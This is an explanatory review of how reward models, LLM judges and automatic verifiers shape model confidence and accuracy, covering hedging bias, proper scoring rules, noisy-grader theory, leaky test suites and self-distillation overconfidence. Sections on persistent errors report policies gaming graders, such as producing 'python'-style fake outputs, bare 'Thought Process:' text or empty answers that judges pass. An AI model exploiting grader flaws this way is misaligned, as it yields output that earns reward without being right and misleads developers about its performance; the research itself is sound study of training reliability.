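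The average, m, has to be updated as the policy improves. When Leng and colleagues fixed m at its starting value, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.23, compared with 0.05 when m was updated. A likely reason is that the policy improved until most of its responses scored above the fixed average, so high confidence almost always increased the reward.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, the adjusted reward is linear in s, so the best stated confidence is always 1 for a response that the policy expects to score above average and 0 for one that it expects to score below. The good ECE must therefore come partly from stopping training before the policy reached these extremes. Second, the formula compares confidence with the reward model's score rather than with correctness. If the reward model gives a fluent wrong answer 1.5 when the average is 1.1, the policy gets a higher reward by stating high confidence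 in it.

Both repairs lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of that gain came from lower confidence overall. Neither repair raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, above its level before PPO. On the mathematics problems without reasoning, ECE was still 0.80 with the second repair. A larger w improved calibration but slightly lowered scores on a test of general conversation, from 8.03 at w = 0.5 to 7.87 at w = 2. Using both repairs together worked no better than using either alone.

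### The bias in newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2024, but this bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them: the leader on the benchmark RewardBench 2, three others near the top, and an older model. The researchers compared plain answers with the same answers prefixed by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

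All five reward models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on these scores could increase its reward by removing hedges, even justified ones.

Fein and colleagues also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the reward model had picked the right answer was 0.35 for the best model, 0.18 for another strong one and about zero for the oldest.

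Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by editing the reward model's internal activations, without retraining it. They took the difference between the average activations for hedged and plain answers, then removed the component of each new activation that lay along that direction. For the confidence labels, they did the same with a direction for each label. At full strength, this edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, probably because the direction in the second model also carried real information about correctness. The strength therefore needs tuning for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on the original or edited reward models, so their results show that the incentive exists but not how strongly policies respond to it.

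### Do judges punish doubt or reward certainty?

The evidence on judges is less one-sided. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that human annotators had marked right or wrong and made three versions of each: neutral, emphatic (with a phrase such as "very confidently") and hedged (with a phrase such as "I'm not sure"). The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the content was correct. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each judge marked correct.

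| Judge | Neutral | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |

Most of these judges penalised hedging, but they didn't reward emphasis. They favoured neutral answers most, except for GPT-4-turbo, which slightly favoured hedged ones. The wording hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on neutral and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

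Hedging also made some verdicts less informative. GPT-4o passed 17.9% of the wrong answers when they were neutral and 11.4% when they were hedged. The share of right answers it passed fell much more, so its Youden index dropped from 0.75 on neutral answers to 0.62 on hedged ones.

In these findings, not every grader rewards confident language. The graders also saw unprompted phrases such as "very confidently", which are a different signal from the numbers given on request in the study by Leng and colleagues. A policy trained on most of these graders would still learn to state everything flatly, without boasts or hedges, and a flat statement of something that is 60% likely sounds surer than it should.

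Later work found that part of the hedging penalty may come from badly built tests. For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote 5,120 short question-and-answer items in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). When their judge graded answers one at a time in a pilot, it heavily penalised hedged ones. After they repaired faulty templates and added quality checks, the penalty largely disappeared, and the judge was right 99.8% of the time.

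The judge still strongly preferred the assertive answer when two answers were equally correct and differed only in style, choosing it in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Datta and Baitalik call this preference specific to their task and protocol, and their questions were evidently easy for the judge. But preference training consists of such comparisons. As a policy improves, more of its paired answers are equally correct, so a stylistic preference like this one determines more of the labels.

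### Why right-or-wrong rewards don't help

Replacing the reward model with a verifier that checks answers against a key removes the preference for a confident tone but doesn't make the policy calibrated. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the policy earns the same reward for an answer whether it states 20% or 99% confidence. Training therefore doesn't directly correct overconfidence that the model already has.

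This reward also encourages guessing. If "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) used this argument to explain why models state falsehoods. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes their remedy, which is to choose a threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A policy with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the chance of being right is exactly t.

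### Paying for accurate confidence

With a threshold, the policy only learns when to answer. Training it to state its confidence accurately requires a reward that depends on the stated confidence. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the policy states a confidence c, its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

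Let p be the policy's true chance of being right. Its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the policy scores best by stating its true probability of being right. A policy that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. A rule that gives the best expected score for the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. The p² term grows with p, so the policy also does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

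A proper scoring rule without that second property can fail badly. Tan and colleagues compared reward schemes on small open models in July 2026. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on a reading task and on the easier questions in a mathematics set. For the hard reading questions, the researchers removed both passages needed for the answer.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Reading, easy | Reading, hard | Mathematics, easy |
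|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.531 |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.511 |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the bottom row, the reward covers only calibration. The highest possible reward is zero, and the policy can always get it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The third row keeps a reward for correctness but doubles the Brier penalty. If an honest, calibrated policy has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3 the expected reward is −0.12, while answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns zero. On the reading task, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, where honest attempts had the lowest expected reward. On the mathematics set, the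 policy almost entirely stopped trying to answer.

The version with the single penalty largely kept its accuracy. On another mathematics set, its policy was well calibrated, while the policy trained on correctness alone was clearly overconfident. This pattern held across most of the models and datasets. The exception was a larger Qwen model that often failed to produce its answer in the required format.

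Other proper rules can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of them gives a reward of c for a right answer stated with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the policy has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.8 lowers its expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. Policies trained on such rules tended to be less overconfident, but this rule also cut accuracy on the easy mathematics questions to 0.331. A rule can make training harder even if it gives the policy no reason to answer wrongly.

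### When the grader is wrong

The derivation above assumes that the grader is always right. Tan and colleagues checked mathematics answers with a program and reading answers by their word overlap with the reference, and they warn that grading errors may affect the policy's confidence. We can calculate the size of this effect.

Suppose a grader passes a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. The policy is right with probability p, so its answer passes with probability

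q = pa + (1 − p)b.

The training program gives the "right" reward whenever the grader passes the answer. The grader's pass rate, q, therefore replaces p in the expected reward, and the Brier-based reward becomes q² − (c − q)². This is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals q. The same holds for every proper scoring rule, because such a rule rewards an accurate forecast of the event that triggers the reward, which here is a pass.

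For the lenient judge from the previous section (a = 0.96, b = 0.75), the pass rate on the pool of 1,000 answers was 87.6%. A policy trained on its verdicts therefore learns to report 87.6% confidence, although 60% of its answers are correct. If the policy can predict which of its wrong answers the judge will reject, its confidence will vary between answers, but the average will still be 87.6%.

The error depends on how hard the questions are:

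| Answers that are right | Confidence the policy learns | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | −0.04 |
| 90% | 93.9% | +0.04 |
| 60% | 87.6% | +0.28 |
| 20% | 79.2% | +0.59 |
| 0% | 75.0% | +0.75 |

Rearranging the formula gives q = b + (a − b)p. The slope, a − b, is the judge's Youden index, here 0.21. When the policy's true accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, its learned confidence falls by only 2.1 points. It learns to state 75% confidence even on questions it always gets wrong. These figures again assume that the judge's error rates are the same on easy and hard questions.

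A stricter grader reduces overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in the same study, would pass 68.9% of the same pool, so the policy would learn to state that confidence. A grader that fails many right answers and passes few wrong ones would make the policy underconfident. In general, the gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy is (1 − p)b − p(1 − a), the share of all answers that the grader wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails.

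In principle, a developer who knows a and b can undo the distortion by computing p = (q − b)/(a − b). For the lenient judge, this gives (0.876 − 0.75)/0.21 = 0.6, the true accuracy. But dividing by 0.21 magnifies any error in q almost fivefold. If the policy's stated confidence is 89.6% instead of 87.6%, the estimated accuracy rises from 60% to about 70%.

The developer also has to notice the problem first, and the final evaluation won't show it if the same judge does the grading. The judge passes 87.6% of the answers and the policy's average confidence is also 87.6%, so the measured calibration gap is zero.

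## What do wrong verdicts do to the next model?

A grader that makes many mistakes can still improve the models that learn from its verdicts. This depends mainly on whether it passes right answers more often than wrong ones and whether it keeps making the same mistakes.

### Filtering, round by round

The lenient judge from earlier cut the pool of 1,000 answers to 876, of which 576 were right and 300, or 34%, were wrong. If the next model learns to match this filtered data exactly, it will be right 66% of the time, up from 60% for the model that wrote the answers.

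The later rounds are easy to calculate using odds. The odds of a right answer start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. The filter keeps 0.96 of the right answers and 0.75 of the wrong ones, so each round multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.75 = 1.28. The odds are 1.92 after one round and 2.46 after two, or accuracies of 66% and 71%. After ten rounds accuracy would be about 95%, even though the judge passes three quarters of the wrong answers each time.

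On some questions, the same judge might pass only 40% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, for example because the right answers have an unusual form and the common mistake looks familiar. Each round then halves the odds of a right answer, so accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and then 27%. If the wrong answers are all the same, the model also becomes more confident in that answer, which grows from 40% of its samples to 57% and then 73%. Measured by agreement among samples, the model would be fairly confident but usually wrong.

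If this class makes up a tenth of all questions, overall accuracy hides the damage:

| Round | Other questions (90%) | Bad class (10%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 66% | 43% | 63% |
| 2 | 71% | 27% | 67% |
| 3 | 76% | 16% | 70% |

These figures assume that each model copies the filtered data perfectly and that nothing it learns from one class affects the other. They also hold the bad class at a tenth of the training data, although its share would shrink because the filter would keep only 560 of every 1,000 answers there, compared with 876 elsewhere. The most doubtful assumption is that the judge's error rates stay the same from round to round while the model's answers change.

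### The boundary at J = 0

Filtering raises accuracy whenever the true positive rate is higher than the false positive rate, that is, when the Youden index J is above zero. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same boundary when verdicts serve as rewards in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training on pass/fail verdicts. The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and the others less likely.

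On average, a right answer earns the true positive rate and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. Subtracting the mean leaves the difference between them, J, unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, then in the simplest version of the analysis p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong answers die out. With J at zero there is no systematic change, and with J below zero wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change in behaviour at a threshold.

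The size of J affects only the speed of training. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader but should reach the same result. The equation also implies that a policy can't learn to answer a question it always gets wrong. At p = 1 the right-hand side is zero, because there are no right answers to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of wrong verdicts by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped correct verdicts at random to imitate imperfect graders. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

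| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction, and a grader only slightly worse than chance almost wiped out the model's ability to solve problems. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy graders eventually lead to the same accuracy as perfect ones. At the same J of 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing right ones. The lenient judge, with a J of 0.21, mostly errs by passing wrong programs.

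The prediction that noise only slows training also requires that there be no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With such a penalty, the effects of the rewards and the penalty eventually balance, at an accuracy that depends on J. A noisy grader then lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training. The penalty also stops a policy from collapsing completely when J is negative.

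Some models tolerate much less noise than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in this kind of training. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### Classes that an average hides

The equation applies to one question at a time, and J can differ between questions, but developers usually measure a single average. In the example with the bad class, the judge passes 90.4% of right answers and 75.5% of wrong ones overall, so its average J is 0.15. Under the theory, a judge with that J would be safe, but this one has a J of −0.4 on a tenth of the questions.

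Real graders make different mistakes on different kinds of answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key, collecting 307,420 verdicts. It rewrote answers in 43 ways that kept them correct, so every rejection was an error. It mainly argues that an average error rate doesn't show which kinds of answer a program gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of such checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

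Such errors also tend to occur together within the groups GRPO compares. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's errors on answers in the same group, and the correlation depended on the form of the answer. Some of the clustering may be due to some questions being harder than others.

A negative J is also likely to turn up on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. If both of the worst figures applied to the same set of answers, the grader would pass 51% of the right ones and 83% of the wrong ones, for a J of −0.32, close to that of the invented class above.

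A negative J on some questions doesn't guarantee that accuracy on them will fall, though. The equation treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In another study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to −1 on each of those. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. The other 60% of questions probably had more influence because the reversed ones were chosen at random and shared no feature that would let the model treat them differently. When the wrong rewards fall on questions with a recognisable feature, such as very large numbers, the model can more easily learn to answer those questions wrongly.

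Average accuracy can hide losses in particular skills even when the verdicts are good. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data, using a strong external model to check the answers. On grade-school mathematics, the model improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. They attribute this to the choice of questions, because a model that writes its own questions tends to write ones it can already answer.

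### Errors that repeat

The calculation that reached 95% accuracy assumed that the judge's errors were random. Each time a wrong answer appeared, the judge had an independent 75% chance of passing it, so a wrong answer that survived one round would probably fail in a later one. But a test suite is a fixed program, so if it passes a wrong solution once, it will pass the same solution every time. Repeating the check won't catch this kind of mistake, a *persistent error*.

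Persistent errors change the result of the worked example. Suppose the 300 wrong answers that passed are of kinds the judge always passes, and the other 100 are of kinds it always fails. Suppose the same is true of the 576 right answers that passed and the 24 that failed. The first filter still raises accuracy from 60% to 66%. But a model that matches the filtered data writes only the kinds of answer that the judge passes, so the second filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 66% in every later round.

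The two judges have the same error rates in the first round. By the second round, the judge with persistent errors passes every answer, right or wrong, and its J has fallen from 0.21 to zero. Accuracy in the bad class falls to 43% and stays there, whereas random errors would have driven it to 27% and lower. In this simple model of filtering, random errors cause changes that compound, while persistent errors cause one change that later models inherit.

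Besides copying, real models can apply what they have learned to new questions, and reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common if it earns reward. A persistent error may therefore stay in the answers where it first appeared, or the model may learn to produce it everywhere, and experiments have found both outcomes.

### A leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the persistent errors of a test suite that developers really use. The preregistered July 2026 experiment compared two sets of training runs, or arms, that differed only in which tests determined the reward. In the leaky arm, a program earned reward by passing the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. In the hardened arm, it instead had to pass the extra tests from the MBPP+ project, about 105 per task.

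In both arms, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, five times each with different random seeds. Zhang then scored the trained models from both arms on 292 new tasks, using only extra tests. Zhang repeated the procedure with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The leaky arm collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this made almost no difference on new tasks. The hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, and the results for all three models were within that margin. The margin is fairly generous, because training raised the pass rate on new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. A loss of 0.74 points, the top of the interval, would be at least a quarter of that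 gain.

Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of those tests are faulty too. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the first model that had earned reward in the leaky arm but failed the extra tests. Of these, 47.6% were wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest had failed for other reasons, such as invalid test inputs or time limits. The share that were wrong was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for the Llama model, though Zhang checked the Llama figure least thoroughly.

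If the models had been learning to exploit the weak tests, falsely rewarded programs should have become more common during training. In the first model, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Their share was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. Zhang then ran new 800-step training runs on those two models and again found no increase, although a rise of about four percentage points could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

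The untrained models were already making these mistakes. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error that Zhang examined, programs that wrongly passed the tests gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often when they came from untrained models as when they came from trained ones. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes and did not introduce new ones. This resembles the persistent judge in the worked example, whose errors neither spread nor died out. If the errors were random, the equation from Rad and colleagues would predict that wrong programs gradually disappear when J is above zero.

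The way GRPO compares answers helps explain why the errors did so little harm. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. But in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only suspect programs.

On new tasks whose original tests were weak, the first model finished 1.6 points lower in the leaky arm than in the hardened arm. This hints at harm, but it may be chance, because the DeepSeek model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

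### When a model finds a trigger

Persistent errors did far more damage in a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimals, using a program that had every correct answer as the grader, and built specific mistakes into it. The models got roughly 20% of the answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect grader.

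| Built-in mistake | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Mostly slower progress, similar final level |
| Fails right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls below the normal level |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls below the normal level |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

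Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The two words had different effects because the models learned the whole style of answer in which each word tends to appear, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. "Certainly" usually opens an ordinary worked solution, so the models still got most of the arithmetic right. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

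Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse the answers containing a trigger would score than the rest of their group under a perfect grader. When a trigger was common at the start, training collapsed if its conditional advantage was negative, and accuracy rose and then stalled if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative advantage usually faded, because learning to answer correctly made them even rarer.

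The collapse can't be predicted from J. The "python" grader never fails a right answer, so its J is 1 minus the false positive rate and can't fall below zero. The two-outcome version of the theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Here, a wrong answer passed whenever it contained "python" and failed otherwise. Answers in the code style always earned reward, while ordinary attempts earned it only about 20% of the time at first, so the policy moved to the code style.

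Reducing a grader's error rate can make the next model less accurate. In one test, a grader passed wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. When the researchers changed it to pass only the errors in one direction, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained on its verdicts ended up less accurate. The change probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

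Rejecting right answers was much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One grader failed every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first included almost all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Zhang's leaky tests did little harm by comparison. Gupta and Joshi argue that the harm depends on whether a policy can find an error and reproduce it. The leaky tests accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, so no single habit earned reward everywhere. For the most common persistent error, all 55 truly wrong programs were different from one another. Egashira's triggers, by contrast, worked on every question.

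The amount of learning may also matter. Zhang's models improved by only two or three points on new tasks, so training had changed them little. Egashira's models went from 20% to about 90% under the perfect grader, and training that strong can also teach a bad habit. Model size alone is a less convincing explanation, since Egashira's smaller model had only slightly more parameters than Zhang's.

Judges seem closer to Egashira's graders than to Zhang's test suite, because some have triggers that work on any question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge approved responses that opened as if reasoning were about to begin, and the policy learned to produce just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed.

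A policy can't trigger errors in an answer key on new questions, but those errors still do harm when they match what the model already tends to say. The survey describes an experiment that replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. Replacing 10% of the labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

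### Filtering towards the verifier's beliefs

Persistent errors can also limit a filter that judges answers by how close they are to its own predictions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in linear regression, where each output y is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus random noise, and the goal is to estimate the true weights, θ*. The filter, or verifier, has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and passes a data point if y is close enough to the value θ_c predicts. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

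The process starts with an estimate from a small set of real data. In each round, the current estimate generates synthetic data, the verifier filters it, and a new estimate is made from the points that pass. A single round of filtering removes some of the random error caused by the small sample, but it also moves the estimate towards the value built into the verifier. The new estimate is better if the verifier's bias is small and enough synthetic points pass.

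Over many rounds, the estimate moves toward θ_c, the verifier's belief. Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the expected distance between the two by at least a constant factor. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise also disappears and the estimate converges to θ_c, regardless of the original data. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

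A small example shows how progress can reverse. Suppose the true weight is 2.0, the verifier's value for it is 2.3, and the first estimate is 1.5. If each round halves the distance to 2.3 and there is no noise, the next four estimates are 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.25. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, stays there for a round, and then grows to 0.2 and 0.25 on its way to 0.3. The final estimate is still better than the first one, but stopping after the first or second round would have given a better result. If the verifier's value had been 2.8, the estimate would eventually have become worse than it was at the start.

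This is consistent with the result that any J above zero leads to the right answer, because Rad and colleagues assumed random errors. Yi's verifier applies the same rule in every round, so it never corrects its own bias.

Yi and colleagues simulated regression with a biased verifier, and over 60 rounds the estimate approached the value the verifier treated as correct, as predicted. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten MNIST digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A second model, the verifier, selected the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. The researchers scored the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). The best filtered generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images, while unfiltered retraining made the images much worse. When the verifier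 was trained on less real data, image quality levelled off early or even declined.

In the third experiment, a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, wrote news summaries and retrained on the best 12.5% for 15 rounds. Its scores improved and then levelled off, but hardly changed without filtering. The filter picked the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, so it used real reference answers. The result therefore supports the prediction of early gains more than the prediction that a model will learn its verifier's errors. The evidence for that second prediction comes mainly from the theorem and the simulation, which use linear regression, and language models are far more complex.

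### Biased selection and lost variety

A filter can also damage a model by accepting too narrow a range of good examples. When models train repeatedly on synthetic data and lose variety or quality, researchers call it *model collapse*. A common defence is to keep the original real data and add each round's synthetic data to it. In a standard mathematical model where the data follow a bell curve and each round adds 200 new samples, this preserves about 99% of the original variance on average, however many rounds follow.

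Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this defence fails when selection is biased. Their filter keeps a fixed share of the samples, choosing those closest to a target such as the average of a hospital's own patient records. They prove that, if the process starts close enough to the target, the data's mean converges to it and the variance falls to zero. The original data stay in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it.

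The variance falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ depends on how much each selection narrows the data. If ψ were 0.5, a hundred times as many rounds would cut the variance to a tenth. Most of the loss therefore comes early, when a developer may see only that the selected samples look good. Similar narrowing in a language model would make repeated samples agree more often, so the model's confidence could rise even if its accuracy did not.

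The experiments used image generators and ten parties, each with a small, skewed set of real images as its reference. In each round, a method selected a quarter of the generated images to add to the pool. The table shows FID after ten rounds on three image datasets. K-means, CenterMatch and CovMatch are existing selection methods that used one party's images as the reference. The two pooled methods combined information from all ten parties without sharing their images.

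| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| K-means | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| CenterMatch | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| CovMatch | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Pooled, one shared reference | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Pooled, separate scores from each party | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two of the three methods with a local reference did worse than random selection. K-means beat random selection on all three datasets, and on CelebA every method did, so a skewed reference doesn't always do harm. Both pooled methods scored better than all the others on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 they also kept more variety. Recall, the share of the real images' range that the generated images cover, was 0.57 and 0.58 with pooling, 0.48 with random selection and between 0.35 and 0.47 with the local methods.

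## Does a student inherit its teacher's overconfidence?

A grader returns a verdict or score for a whole answer, while a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, which the student learns to match. Developers call this *distillation* and often use it to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one. If a student copied its teacher perfectly and both had the same information, it would be right exactly as often as the teacher, with the same confidence, so it would have the same calibration gap.

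A teacher and its student often differ in information or ability. The teacher may be given information that the student never gets, so the student can copy the teacher's certainty without matching its accuracy. The teacher may also be the less capable model, in which case the student can correctly answer questions that the teacher gets wrong.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. A student trained this way gets little practice in continuing from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* lets the student write the answer instead. At each token of that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A common loss at each token is the reverse KL divergence,

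Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. It is zero when the two match. It becomes large when the student gives substantial probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

The teacher doesn't have to be a second model. In *self-distillation*, one model plays both roles, and the teacher's prompt contains extra information, the *privileged context*. With a method called SDFT, this is a correct answer from the dataset. With another, SDPO, it can be one of the model's own attempts that passed a check. The student's prompt contains only the question, as it will when people use the model. (Here the extra information comes from outside the model, unlike when a model trains on its own answers for many rounds.)

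*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches overconfidence. The teacher is confident because its prompt contains the solution, and the student learns to be equally confident without it. When models state their confidence at the end of an answer, the student can learn to state high confidence too. In the paper's example of an SDFT prompt, the correct answer given to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher predicts a high number in that position and the student learns to write one.

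### Missing information and selected information

The argument has three propositions. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and let μ_T(x, z) be the chance of a correct answer given both x and the privileged context z.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that the student can't reproduce μ_T, because μ_T depends on the context z and the student sees only the question. Suppose μ_T is 90% for half of a question's possible contexts and 30% for the other half. The student can't return both numbers, so it minimizes squared error by predicting their average, 60%. The proof shows that this average equals μ(x), provided that the context only reveals how likely an answer is to be right and doesn't change how often answers are right.

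Missing information doesn't have to make a student overconfident. A student that stated 60% here and was right 60% of the time would be calibrated, though it would discriminate less well than the teacher because it couldn't separate the 90% cases from the 30% cases.

The next proposition is about entropy. If A is the reasoning and answer that a model writes, then

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X),

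where H is entropy and I, the mutual information, measures how much the context reveals about A. Whenever the context reveals something, I is positive and the teacher's output is less spread out than the question alone would justify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitating the teacher makes the student's probabilities too sharp, and they call this entropy collapse.

The equation doesn't prove that conclusion. A teacher can be sure of option A in one context and option B in another, so its average over contexts can still be spread across both options. Whether the student learns this average depends on the loss. For example, a group of questions may look identical to the student, with option A right for 80% of them and B for the other 20%. If the teacher always gives 99% to the right option, its average probability for A is 0.79, and a student trained with ordinary cross-entropy would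 learn that value. A student that minimises the reverse KL divergence averages the teacher's log-odds instead and gives A a probability of 0.94, which is overconfident because A is right for only 80% of the questions it can't tell apart. If A and B were right equally often, both losses would give 0.5.

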